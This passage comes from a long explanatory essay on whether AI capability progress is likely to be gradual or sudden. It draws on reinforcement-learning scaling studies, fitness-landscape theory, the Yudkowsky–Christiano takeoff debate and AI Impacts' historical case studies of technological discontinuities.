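Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. For the best recipe, B was about 2, so compute must grow ninefold to take the score from 10% to 90% of its total gain. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run on a model with 8 billion weights closely predicted the score at 100,000 GPU-hours.

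The forecast covers only a doubling of compute, and it is little help in predicting progress on problems still on a plateau. The score was an average over 1,000 problems, some of which the model could already solve. The fits also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve was less regular. Problems on which every attempt fails have no effect on training, so a smooth curve doesn't show when the model will begin to solve them.

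The ceiling of a training curve is harder to forecast than its next stretch. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to 200 steps of training on Qwen3-14B-Base, one with a ceiling and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Over that range, the two were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to 350 steps, a run on mathematics alone followed the rising formula more closely, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning tests. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute,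 so some of the settings are predictable too.

### New abilities or existing ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's rare successes more common, the base model limits what training can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

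A trained model can beat its base model on a single attempt but lose to it over many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. The average for a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base models' rare correct answers and found that most of these problems had at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' results. Learning from a stronger model's worked answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

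The base model may have had a tiny chance of solving even Sun and colleagues' puzzles, although its success rate seemed to rise from zero to nearly 100%. It failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 problems, but a model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts on average would still have a 28% chance of failing all 12,800. Partial credit may have raised the base model's chance of success far enough for ordinary training to take over.

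Evidence from 2026 suggests that both sides are partly right. Cheng and colleagues found that training usually lowered the share of mathematics problems solved within 1,024 attempts. But on the planning task BoxNet, it raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, and the success rate of single attempts from 3.8% to 9.9%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen is a small sample, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time. In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also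 strengthened wrong moves.

Whether an ability is strictly new matters less for the pace of progress than whether it is reliable. A solution that a model finds once in a million attempts is useless to nearly everyone, so training that makes it reliable produces a jump in what people can do with the model. Repeated attempts and a checker could find some rare solutions without any training. But if no attempt is right, reinforcement learning on that task alone has no successes to build on, and the developer has to change the base model, the problems or the reward.

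### When the score points the wrong way

Some rewards are plentiful but lead away from the best solution, and researchers call such objectives deceptive. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which training at first makes the best action less likely, because other actions look better until the model has learned what to do later in the chain. By the time the best action looks better, the model rarely tries it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example in which training from a badly chosen starting point stayed near an inferior action for about eight million steps. Adding a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied made the escape much faster.

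Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took the case for variety much further in 2011. They evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. In their hard maze, the direct route led into dead ends, and the way out first led away from the exit. Favouring networks whose robots finished closest to the exit solved it in 3 of 40 runs. Their alternative, novelty search, favoured networks whose robots finished far from where earlier ones had, regardless of their distance from the exit, and solved it in 39.

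Novelty search fails when there are too many ways to be new. The maze's walls limited where a robot could finish, so a search for new endpoints soon had to explore the corridors that led out. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep ending up in new places in the empty space outside, and the search rarely reached the exit.

### Evolutionary search over programs

Evolution can also search over computer programs. Most random changes to a program break it, so improvements are very rare. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models propose the changes instead. Their changes are far more likely to be useful, much as pretraining makes success more likely in reinforcement learning. An automatic test scores each new program, and a database keeps the good ones as starting points for further changes. It also keeps unusual ones, because they may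 later lead to better programs.

One of its results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from Volker Strassen's work in 1969, needed 49. The record had stood for 56 years, but the gain was small. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the new method saves about 12% of the multiplications.

The best score found so far in such a search can only stay level or rise, so its graph is always a staircase. This is true even of blind guessing. Among 1,000 independent guesses with continuous scores, about 7.5 set a new record on average, counting the first, and among a million, about 14 do. Long flat stretches therefore don't show that the landscape is rugged or that the search has finished. In evolutionary search, unlike guessing, new programs build on old ones, and one improvement can make several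 more possible.

Later systems found improvements in fewer attempts or made larger ones. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to those it already has. In 2025 it slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 26 circles in a square after trying only about 150 programs. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train the language model during the search itself. On a problem of Paul Erdős about splitting a list of numbers into two halves, mathematicians had lowered an upper bound to 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to 0.380924. TTT-Discover reduced it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's but only about 0.01% of the bound.

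## Rugged landscapes and the argument from human evolution

Biologists used landscapes to think about search long before computer scientists did. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright imagined every possible combination of genes as a point on a map, where height represented fitness, roughly how well carriers of those genes survive and reproduce. Because higher is better on this map, a search gets stuck on low peaks instead of in shallow dips. Wright worried that a population would climb the nearest peak and stay there, because every route to a higher one led down first. Researchers who search over AI designs may face similar peaks. Evolution is also the only search known to have produced human intelligence, so both sides of the argument about sudden AI progress use it as evidence.

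### Counting peaks

With N genes that each have two versions, there are 2^N possible genotypes (complete sets of gene versions). Each genotype has N neighbours that differ from it in one gene. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, a population acts like a single walker that moves only to fitter neighbours. It stops at a peak, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours.

A landscape can have several peaks only if genes interact. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. If each mutation has the same effect whatever the other genes are, a population ten mutations below the top can acquire them in any order. That gives 10!, or about 3.6 million, direct routes, all uphill at every step. A second peak requires at least one pair of mutations that each do harm alone but help once the other is present. But a landscape with many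 genes can be full of such pairs and still have only one peak.

In the NK model, the number K sets how much genes interact. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) traces the model to work by Stuart Kauffman, Simon Levin and Edward Weinberger in the late 1980s. Each of the N genes makes a random contribution to fitness that depends on its own version and the versions of K other genes. When K is 0, a population can improve each gene separately, so it reaches the single peak from any starting point.

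When K is N − 1, changing any gene randomly redraws every gene's fitness contribution, so a genotype's fitness is independent of its neighbours' fitness. A genotype is a peak if its fitness is the highest of N + 1 random draws, its own and those of its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N genotypes, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1).

| Genes | Genotypes | Expected peaks | Chance that a given genotype is a peak |
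|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 93 | 1 in 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 49,932 | 1 in 21 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27 billion | 1 in 41 |

Adding genes creates many more peaks, even though any given genotype becomes less likely to be one. That lower chance doesn't help a population much, because the population soon reaches genotypes with few fitter neighbours. On average, a random uphill step halves the share of genotypes that are fitter still, so a population with 20 neighbouring genotypes usually gets stuck within a handful of steps. The peaks also get lower as N grows, according to *Models of Extinction*, because total fitness is an average of more random numbers.

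Intermediate values of K give landscapes between these extremes. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) used a landscape with 16 genes and K = 5, which had 296 peaks. A fully random landscape of that size would have about 3,900. The average genotype had 60% of the fitness of the best one, and the average local peak had 81%, about halfway from the average genotype to the best.

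Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) write in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* that real landscapes are less rugged than the fully random model. They also show that the number of peaks depends on which genes interact with which, not only on K. For a large class of interaction patterns, the chance that any uphill path crosses the whole landscape shrinks exponentially as the number of genes grows.

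### Ways round the valleys

*Dynamic Landscapes* (2012) describes the biologist Ronald Fisher's early answer to Wright, that with enough dimensions most apparent peaks are really saddle points. The same argument later reassured people about local minima in large neural networks.

Neutral networks offer populations another way off a local peak. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, the physical result that selection acts on. For example, many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. A population can drift from one such sequence to the next without losing fitness, until it reaches one that is one mutation away from a fitter shape.

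Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, calculated how much this helps if each phenotype has a random fitness. A connected set of equivalent genotypes that borders on E other phenotypes has a 1/(E + 1) chance of being a peak. A single genotype that borders on 20 other phenotypes has a 1 in 21 chance of being a trap, compared with 1 in 501 for a set that borders on 500. Such a trap also tends to have high fitness, because it has to be fitter than all 500 neighbouring phenotypes. The formula closely matched simulations on nine genotype–phenotype maps, including RNA folding.

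A large flat area doesn't help if few other areas border it. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (2026) found simulated landscapes with few peaks in which populations still could not reliably reach high fitness. The rules that turn genes into phenotypes also matter. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (2026) simulated evolution under ten sets of rules for how RNA letters pair up. On average, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness under three of the sets, including the natural one, compared with fewer than 70% under the four worst.

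Populations can sometimes also cross a valley directly. In simulations from *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (2013), populations could reach a target in two mutations by passing through a genotype with 30% lower fitness, or take a longer route along a level ridge. They took the shorter route through the valley unless mutations were very rare.

### What measured landscapes look like

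Biologists can now measure small landscapes almost completely. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou and colleagues edited nine DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants in the presence of an antibiotic. They found 514 peaks. If fitness were random, there would be several thousand, because each variant has 27 neighbours and about one in 28 would be fitter than all of its neighbours. Many uphill paths led to the highest peaks. The theoretical ecologist James O'Dwyer told Quanta Magazine that nobody could have taken this for granted.

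Other measured landscapes have many peaks too. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* (2024) examined about 17,800 variants of a DNA site that a regulatory protein binds. It found 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 were better than the natural version. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (2026) found peaks scattered almost as widely as randomly chosen variants, so a high peak may be within reach of many starting points.

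These experiments undermine the simple argument that a search will get stuck if its landscape has many peaks. We can learn much less from them about how minds evolved, because they cover a few DNA letters in bacteria, while a brain depends on thousands of genes.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in late 2008 that the space of possible minds might contain a sharp rise, where a few final changes to a mediocre design produce an excellent one. His main evidence was that humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, share about 95% of their DNA by his figure, and have broadly similar brains, yet only humans build cities and do science.

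In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he described three ways in which steady search can give abrupt results:

- In a cascade, each improvement opens the way to the next. Perhaps modelling other apes led to better self-modelling, which supported language, which led to politics and rewarded cleverness. Natural selection need not have sped up at any point. In human history, farming similarly led to trade, debt records and writing.
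- In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into its input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each splitting atom caused 1.0006 further splits on average. After 10,000 rounds that multiplies the reaction about 400-fold, whereas at 0.9994 it would shrink to about a four-hundredth. He conceded that self-improving AI would be less regular, because nobody can make the same discovery twice.
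- An insight makes a whole class of problems cheaper to solve, as calculus did. Evolution's nearest equivalent may be the ribosome, the part of a cell that can build almost any protein.

Yudkowsky called the comparison with chimpanzees only a light suggestion. It has a sample size of one, and it might not apply to AI that human programmers build. A few million years is also long enough for much complex adaptation, so the difference between humans and chimpanzees may be the sum of many changes. No single change can have been a literal missing gear, because the ancestors without it were already functioning animals. If the decisive change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, he would not expect AI development to show the same jump.

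### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it is no surprise if simple changes would have made them much better at these things. Evolution can't select a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even though the group gains a lot.

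Christiano claims that a search improves gradually on the measure it optimises, while other measures can change very fast. For example, when manufacturers added a camera flash to mobile phones, phones suddenly became much better torches. Nobody had been trying to improve them as torches, and a torch company would have made such an easy improvement earlier. Because AI developers try to make their systems useful, they should find changes that greatly increase usefulness early and apply them to systems that are still weak in other ways.

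AI Impacts similarly argues that humans may not have been disproportionately better than earlier hominids at what evolution selected for, which was short-term physical and social success. It says a search for human-like achievement could instead probably have produced human-like but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined two assumptions behind Christiano's reply. He gave a probability of 50% to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the second, that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the reply needs both assumptions and they are independent, the probability that it holds is only 15%. But Ngo described the arguments as very speculative, and they made him only slightly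 more inclined to expect a very fast transition.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. It may be of little use to them (40%), evolution may not have selected for it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for them to acquire (15%). Only the second clearly supports Christiano. The first could produce a sharp rise even in a search that aims for culture from the start. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts at copying, counting the one that fails:

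| Chance of copying correctly | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Small gains in accuracy therefore matter most when copying is already good. But some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species would acquire the easier ones first, so its total stock of culture could still grow gradually.

On the second assumption, Ngo points out that researchers overlook things too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limitations of such networks. And gradient descent settles the details of a modern system, so training on a badly chosen target could miss an important ability for much the same reason that evolution did.

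### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a long exchange that begins with Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage response to the essay. Yudkowsky accepted that a search for generality should produce a somewhat different curve from evolution's. But he argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case is still evidence about the space of designs, because it shows that a small change to a design can add many abilities at once. Evolution added a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's life. The resulting brain was selected for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet it eventually enabled humans to build nuclear power stations.

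He also rejected the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least a tenth of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but none flew almost as well. In his view, people can always find a precursor afterwards, which proves little about whether it mattered at the time.

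Christiano argued that if generality is very valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general AIs will be weaker than humans. Yudkowsky called this very plausible but denied that it guarantees years of gradual progress, because developers could give such a system a hundred times more computing power soon after it appeared.

Yudkowsky is right that the design space isn't necessarily smooth just because evolution didn't select for technology. But his examples show only that sharp thresholds exist, not that they are common or that one lies ahead for AI. The chimpanzee case is weaker evidence than it first seems, because either a steep landscape or selection for traits other than technological ability could explain it.

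### A simple core of intelligence

A sharp rise would be more likely if general intelligence depends on one simple idea. A simple idea takes few steps to discover, and if it is also very valuable, each step could bring a large gain. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence is like this, including that evolution found it fairly quickly and that the mental moves needed for the board game Go might, with some additions, be enough for a wide range of intellectual work.

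AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet jumps in technology are rare. The argument would succeed only if intelligence were unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than historians have noticed.

The simple idea may also have been found already. If deep learning is that idea and mainly needs more hardware, the remaining progress should normally be as gradual as the growth in hardware. A related argument holds that humans differ from apes chiefly in brain size, so larger AI systems should bring outsized gains. But if making systems larger were such an easy way to improve them, developers would already be doing it heavily by the time their systems approached human ability.

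### Culture as a bottleneck

Quintin Pope explains the human jump differently in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, and only genes carry over. Culture let humans pass some of what they learned to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would accumulate information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

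On this account, individual brains could have improved smoothly, and the jump came when people began to pass on a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost. This also explains Yudkowsky's example of nuclear power stations, since no individual could work out how to build one without inheriting centuries of knowledge.

Pope argues that AI development has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and making one small change to the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier effort would add relatively little.

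Pope's estimate is crude because it treats a moment of learning in a brain as at least as informative as a generation of selection. It also leaves Ngo's puzzle partly open, since something had to change before our ancestors, unlike chimpanzees, could accumulate culture. But Pope identifies a specific mechanism, and anyone who applies the human case to AI needs to find an equivalent in AI. He still thinks fast progress is possible if AIs speed up AI research or gather their own training data.

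### Whether designs need a continuous path

Evolution and gradient descent both move in small steps, but engineers can start afresh. They didn't invent the aeroplane by adjusting carriages, or the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. The transformer wasn't a small modification of the simple, fully connected networks that came decades earlier. Some people conclude that technological development is a discrete search, with no continuous path between designs, and that progress should therefore come in jumps.

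However, a new design can be very different without being much better. Cars were not developed from horses, but in 1910 they were only a little better as transport. New technologies often start out worse than the old ones, and people switch once the new ones are slightly ahead, so the best available performance can rise smoothly even when the designs have nothing in common. The transformer also had useful predecessors. Attention, its central component, had improved machine translation for about three years before anyone built a network around it.

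Smooth progress therefore requires only a chain of useful intermediates or many small, separate improvements. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, participants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 distinct innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each. But the chain is sometimes short. Neural networks overtook hand-designed translation systems within a few years of their first serious use in 2014.

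An intermediate step can also be worse than the one before it. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* (2012) cites a simulation in which nearly a third of improved variants could be reached only through a less fit one. Engineers can cross such valleys more easily than evolution can, because they can change several parts at once and their prototypes don't have to survive on their own.

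In the random landscape with 20 genes, a search that tests every change of one or two genes compares each genotype with 210 others instead of 20, which cuts the expected number of traps from 49,932 to 4,970. If it also tests every change of three genes, it compares each genotype with 1,350 others, and the expected number of traps falls to 776. Larger moves escape more traps but require far more tests, unless the searcher knows which distant designs are worth trying. Yudkowsky calls this knowledge insight. It makes a search less likely to get stuck, but it also makes progress less smooth, because the whole gain from crossing a valley arrives at once.

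### What each view predicts

If Yudkowsky is right, an AI with nearly all the parts of a general intelligence could have little effect on the world. A small design change would then improve it in many unrelated fields at once, with no matching change in its training data.

Christiano's premises imply that general but weaker systems will come first and that people will find them valuable. He made this precise by forecasting that world output will double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky predicts that no such four-year doubling will come first.

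Chatbots attempt almost any written task, though less reliably than an expert, which fits the first part of Christiano's prediction. They have been far more useful than the comparison with chimpanzees would suggest. But they don't refute Yudkowsky, who in 2021 already considered language models broad but shallow and thought a deeper kind of generality could still follow.

Pope expects a sudden gain in generality only with new training data or a new way for AIs to build on one another's work, so on this view a change in how systems learn is a better warning sign than a clever new architecture. On Ngo's argument, the longer researchers overlook a simple and powerful idea, the larger the jump when somebody tries it, especially if computing power has grown in the meantime.

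## How often one discovery produces a large jump

The human case shows at most that a sharp rise is possible. To estimate how often a single advance brings a large jump, we need records from many technologies, including those that improved steadily.

The largest collection is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020. It gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. According to AI Impacts, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty, and image searches for steep-looking graphs, among other sources. The group followed up those it could find data for and ended with 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

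A jump counted if it put a trend at least ten years ahead of its earlier pace. The researchers found 88 such jumps in 20 of the trends, and 39 of them were of a century or more. Many broke from trends too sparse or noisy to extrapolate. For example, two early cotton gins each seem to be more than a thousand years ahead, but records from the 1700s are so poor that earlier machines may be missing from them. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large (at least a century) and robust (a clear break with an established trend).

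| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
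| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

### Why the count is only an upper bound

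Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this share probably overstates the chance that an arbitrary technology will have one. If people were ten times as likely to notice and suggest a trend with a jump as one without, a true share of about 4% would show up as 32%. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. The true share could also be higher, since the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

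Selection may not fully explain how many jumps the team found. Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team found many in places where it wasn't particularly looking for them. But the ten events are not all independent evidence, since four of them come from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

Jumps were also concentrated in measures that few people were trying to maximise. Sixteen of the trends tracked what the group called "product features", which are qualities that are good to have but are not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day. They had two jumps in total, neither as large as a century of progress. This fits Christiano's claim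 that a search improves gradually on the measure it optimises, although six trends are very few. Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, one in chess and one in image recognition, and neither jumped by ten years.

A jump is often the start of faster progress. In fifteen of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. Around the jump of 1987, the pace increased to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and there are clear exceptions. For example, after a burst of pyramid building, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

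### Sempere's prior

To get closer to a true base rate, Nuño Sempere started from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list whose compilers were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere looked briefly at 50 technologies and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had a discontinuity that looked big.

Sempere then assumed that a thorough investigation would confirm only a third of the twelve as large and robust. That leaves 4 of 50, or roughly 10% after generous rounding. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies, which allows a small check on that assumption. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the twelve would be confirmed.

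Among technologies that had a big jump, excluding printing, Sempere found that the jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. That is about a 1% chance per year. Sempere guessed higher for AI, giving it a 30% chance of ever having a large and robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance per year. Together these give about 5% over a decade. Sempere admitted that the adjustment for AI followed no particular principle, and noted that such estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

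This is a better starting point than 32%, but a weak one. The judgments mostly rest on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles, and a technology that made a dramatic leap is more likely to get onto such a list. A member of AI Impacts also pointed out that a broad entry like robotics contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump that hardly matters to the whole. Sempere then sorted the list into broad and narrow entries. Both groups had the same share of big jumps, 24%, though medium-sized jumps were more common among the broad entries.

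### When range has to come before speed

A base rate treats all technologies alike, but some jumps have causes that would be visible in advance. Take the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and aeroplanes had been improving since 1903. The record for crossing the ocean depended on both speed and range:

record = speed of the fastest vehicle that can travel about 1,600 miles without stopping.

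The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, an average speed that the fastest liners reached around 1909. Grace points out that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, which nobody would have counted as a discontinuity. It could actually fly only a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes gained speed much faster than ships, but this did not affect the transatlantic record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown had enough range to cross. They crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner, so all the gains in speed since 1903 entered the record at once.

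With the intercontinental missile, range and speed were tied together even more tightly. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to start fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It moves over the ground at v/√2. To travel a distance R it therefore needs a ground speed of

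√(gR/2).

For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots. The fastest aeroplane to cross the ocean in 1945, a Lockheed Constellation, flew at 288 knots. Germany's V-2 rocket was much faster than any aeroplane in 1944, but its range of about 200 miles was too short for the crossing. A ballistic missile cannot cross the Atlantic slowly, so the first one to cross was bound to beat aeroplanes by a huge margin unless they had improved just as much by then. The Soviet R-7 flew at around 10,000 knots in 1957, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts it about 500 years ahead of the trend.

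AI could meet thresholds of this kind wherever a job requires many abilities at once. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which people will allow on the road only once it can handle every ordinary situation. By then it may be far better than a human driver at noticing bicycles, so cycling could become much safer as soon as such cars are common. The group points out, however, that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. But a computer that reacts in a millisecond is of little help to a human driver if it can't drive safely itself. A jump from uneven abilities is therefore most likely where a machine's best abilities become useful only once it can do the whole job alone.

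### A new source of energy

Nuclear weapons were a large jump because they used a new source of energy, not because a slow trend crossed a threshold on another measure. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms together. Fission splits the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger, and a kilogram of plutonium that splits completely releases as much energy as roughly 17,000 tonnes of TNT. Early bombs were very inefficient. The one dropped on Nagasaki weighed almost five tonnes, and only about a kilogram of its plutonium split, but that was enough for the 4,500-fold advantage over TNT mentioned in the first section.

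Even a crude first nuclear bomb was therefore bound to be thousands of times better than the best chemical explosive, because there was no energy source in between that engineers could have used first. The chain reaction added another threshold, since it dies out unless enough material is present. Grace also mentions the investment, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the timing. Physicists discovered fission only in late 1938, when a huge bomb project was already worthwhile for a government. An earlier discovery might have led to years of small, weak experiments, but these would hardly have filled the energy gap between chemical and nuclear explosives.

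### Which jumps people could have forecast

The missile is the clearest case of a jump that somebody could have predicted from trends alone. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes were, and the formula above gives the speed needed to cross an ocean. In the early 1950s an observer could have extrapolated the trend in rocket range to estimate when the jump would come, and used physics to estimate its size. The 1919 flight was predictable in the same way, since anyone could look up the speed and range of aeroplanes. In both cases an observer would have had to track the improving technology as well as the transatlantic record to see the jump coming.

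Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of earlier explosives, but once fission was known, it was possible to calculate how powerful such a bomb would be. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a bomb with five kilograms of uranium would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. They were right about the scale of the jump five years before it happened, but their memorandum was secret.

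Theory can also mislead researchers. In 1957 physicists developed a theory of superconductivity, which they took to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). YBa₂Cu₃O₇ still superconducts above 90 kelvin. The only hint came a year before its discovery, when a related ceramic superconducted at about 30 kelvin.

The Paris Gun would have been hard to foresee for a different reason. It fired shells 25 miles up, while the previous record that AI Impacts knows of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but Germany wanted it to frighten the people of Paris. If such a gun had been feasible for years, as Grace suggests, a forecaster would have had to predict that somebody would want one.

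### How investment could smooth a threshold

AI Impacts argues that a technology's value may jump less than one would think when it reaches a threshold where a little more ability suddenly makes it far more useful. Many people expect AI to reach such a threshold, for example when it can replace a worker. In AI Impacts' example, existing guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one just below that speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun, so they would build it early, while it was still extremely expensive. The speed of guns would jump fivefold, but buyers would pay a much higher price for the better gun, so its value for money would barely change.

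If this argument is right, thresholds should make technical measures jump more and measures of value change more smoothly. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they clearly jumped in power but not in value for money. The group says it does not know how well supported the argument is in general.

It relies on several conditions that often don't hold. Investors have to know where the threshold is and believe that money can get them across it. They had little reason to fund a warm superconductor in 1980, when theory seemed to rule one out. Investors also have to act on what they know. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858 after working for about a month. It took eight years to get another, mostly because of a lack of support, even though the benefit had been obvious enough that crowds celebrated in the streets. According to Grace, the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus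 Field, may have brought the transatlantic telegraph forward by years.

The argument is weaker still for software. A better gun may stay expensive to manufacture, which keeps its price close to its value, but a program costs almost nothing to copy. If competition then drives the price down, most of the gain goes to users, and it can reach them quickly. The argument works better for AI systems that need a lot of computing power to run, because early versions can be available but too expensive for most uses.

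A related claim is that AI will become suddenly valuable when it overtakes humans. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and jobs differ in what they require, so AI would overtake different people at different tasks over a long period. The gain in value would be spread over that period unless human abilities cover only a narrow range.

### Jumps in algorithms

Algorithms, the step-by-step methods programs use to solve problems, are a closer comparison to AI than ships and explosives are, because a new algorithm can spread without new factories.

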